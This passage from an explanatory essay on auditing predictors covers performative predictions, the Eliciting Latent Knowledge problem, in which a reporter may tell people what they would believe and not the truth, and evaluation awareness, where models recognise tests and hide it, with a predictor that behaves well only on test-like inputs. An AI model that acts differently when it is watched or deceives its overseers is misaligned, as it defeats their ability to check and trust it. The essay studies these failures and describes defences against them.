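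The weights may also be too hard for the testers to compute. In the hidden-rule example, someone who knows the rule could send predictor A only inputs with outcome 1. A would still predict 1/2 for each, even though every outcome is 1. The correct weights are 2 for inputs with outcome 1 and 0 for the rest, so computing them means computing the rule. Universal adaptability therefore protects against changes that the test class can describe, but not against an opponent who selects cases using knowledge the testers lack.

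### Predictions that change outcomes

Many US school districts estimate each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those at risk. If a student with a forecast of 30% gets a tutor and then graduates, the forecast looks wrong because the school acted on it.

A forecast can also bring about the outcome that confirms it. Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants it forecasts are less likely to repay. If it forecasts that 60% of a certain group will repay, it charges them the high rate, and 60% repay. If it forecasts 90% for the same group, it charges them the low rate, and 90% repay. Both forecasts are calibrated, so a tester who compares forecasts with later outcomes finds no fault in either. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, cite a proof that a decision rule can be the best choice for the data it generates and still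 be arbitrarily worse than another available rule.

Their own method covers *outcome performativity*, in which a decision can affect a person's outcome but not who that person is or what the records contain. The true probability becomes p*(x, d), the chance of a yes for input x after decision d. The predictor must likewise give a probability p(x, d) for every possible decision.

One of their examples can be put in terms of two equally common kinds of student, each suited to a different one of two school programmes. Students in the programme that suits them graduate 90% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. If the school assigns programmes at random, half of each kind of student graduate, and so do half of the students in each programme. A standard logistic regression, with one term for the kind of student and one for the programme, therefore predicts a 50% chance of graduating for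 everyone, which can't help the school choose a programme for each student.

Kim and Perdomo adapt loss OI to this setting. For every decision rule h in a class, the average loss from following h must be nearly the same on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated with the probabilities p(x, h(x)). The constant forecast of 50% fails for the rule "assign the suitable programme", because 90% of real students graduate under that rule but 50% of simulated ones do. Kim and Perdomo also require this agreement for the decisions that the predictor recommends.

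Together these conditions restore omniprediction, by the same argument as for loss OI. The guarantee covers any collection of bounded losses, even opposing ones, so people can use the same predictor whether they want as many yes outcomes as possible or as few as possible.

A trial that assigns decisions at random can test a rule h without putting it into practice, because the cases in which the random decision matches h(x) show how well h would have done. With ten possible decisions, a trial of 10,000 students provides about 1,000 such cases for each rule.

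Finding the recommended decision requires evaluating p for every possible decision. This could make the predictor grow exponentially with the number of corrections, as it does with oracle access. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by computing the probabilities for all decisions together, which keeps the predictor's size polynomial in the number of decisions.

The method needs a randomized trial, and the work leaves open how to learn such predictors from ordinary records. The method also excludes *strategic classification*, where people change their own records to get a better forecast. Since p*(x, d) depends only on the decision about one person, it can't describe a traffic jam caused by thousands of drivers following the same route recommendation. The method does allow the population to change for unrelated reasons if the weights describing the change belong to a class fixed in advance. The bound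 on the predictor's size then grows with the square of the largest weight, so a largest weight of 4 multiplies the bound by 16.

### Outcomes that nobody can check

Sometimes the only record of an outcome is a person's judgement, which may be wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security cameras will show after each possible action. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the footage looks normal, but the predictor's internal calculations may still represent the theft.

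The researchers want to train a *reporter*, a program that reads those internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it only on answers that people give. An honest reporter would translate what the predictor's calculations represent. Another possible reporter works out what a person who saw the footage would believe and gives that answer, which matches the honest reporter's answer whenever the person is right.

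Suppose there are 1,000 test cases, and in ten of them fake footage leads people to answer wrongly that the diamond is still there. The honest reporter matches people's answers in 990 cases, and the other reporter matches them in all 1,000. If the testers leave out all ten cases, the two reporters get identical results. If they include them, the distinguisher that outputs yes when the answer is "still there" has an advantage of 0.01 against the honest reporter and none against the other. With ε lowered to 0.005, the natural repair for rare errors, the test would reject the honest reporter and pass the other. More computing power wouldn't help, because the test would still treat people's answers as the truth.

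Christiano and colleagues consider several fixes, but they describe a way each could fail and leave the problem open. People could use AI assistants to label harder cases correctly, but some cases might still be too hard. Training could favour simpler reporters, since a reporter that predicts a person's beliefs needs a model of that person. But translating the predictor's concepts into human ones might be more complicated than modelling the person.

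Burns, Ye and colleagues later looked for truth inside language models without using human answers, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two opposite statements and searched the model's internal activity for a quantity that behaves like a probability of truth, so that its values for the two statements add up to 1. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other features meet the same condition. In one experiment they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, and the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a consistency check can't separate the two reporters in the vault example.

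Mallen, Brumley and colleagues report more encouraging evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then fitted *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, using only the prompts with Alice. On the prompts with Bob, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the performance lost to the errors, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. So the models still represented many of the right answers. However, the researchers had created the errors and knew the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that probes work on questions that people can't answer.

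### Tests that the predictor can recognize

Auditors normally assume that their test inputs resemble those in actual use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute runs before AI models are released. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an account on the Chinese news site iFeng, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

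A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit by Anthropic that also examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

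A model may recognize that it is being evaluated without saying so in its output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate evaluation prompts from prompts in real use. The model therefore represents the two kinds of prompt differently.

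Passing the tests rules out errors in later use only under the assumption that the audit inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose a predictor gives the right probability whenever an input looks like a test, and the wrong one otherwise. If every audit input looks like a test, no distinguisher has any advantage during the audit, however large the test class and however small ε. Universal adaptability can't fix this, because no weighting of the test inputs produces the kind of input on which the predictor fails. Query access has the same weakness if the inputs the auditor makes up look artificial.

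If the predictor recognizes tests imperfectly, the tester may still detect its errors. Suppose it errs whenever an input looks like real use, as 5% of test inputs and 95% of inputs in real use do. It is then wrong on 5% of the tests, which a suitable distinguisher may detect at ε = 0.01, and on 95% of inputs in real use.

If no procedure about as powerful as the predictor can distinguish test inputs from real ones with an advantage above δ, then the rate of any checkable behaviour of the predictor in real use exceeds its rate in tests by at most δ. Otherwise, running the predictor and checking for that behaviour would distinguish the two kinds of input. With δ = 0.02, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of tests occurs in at most 3% of real cases. The predictor is the distinguisher here, so the tester's task gets harder as the predictor gets stronger.

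The most reliable fix is to let the predictor answer real cases and only then choose at random which answers to check. The checked cases then have the same distribution as the rest, and the predictor cannot treat them differently. This works for survival forecasts because their outcomes become known anyway. It is unsuitable for testing whether an AI model would help with a serious attack, because the tester can't wait for a real one.

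For such questions, testers can make the artificial cases more realistic or examine the model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognized a test, which would make their written output less useful as evidence. cheema recommends aiming for *evaluation invariance*, where a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a probe locates the internal signal for "this is a test", testers can weaken that signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Weakening it may also disturb other parts of the model, so a change doesn't by itself prove that the model had been acting differently because of the test.
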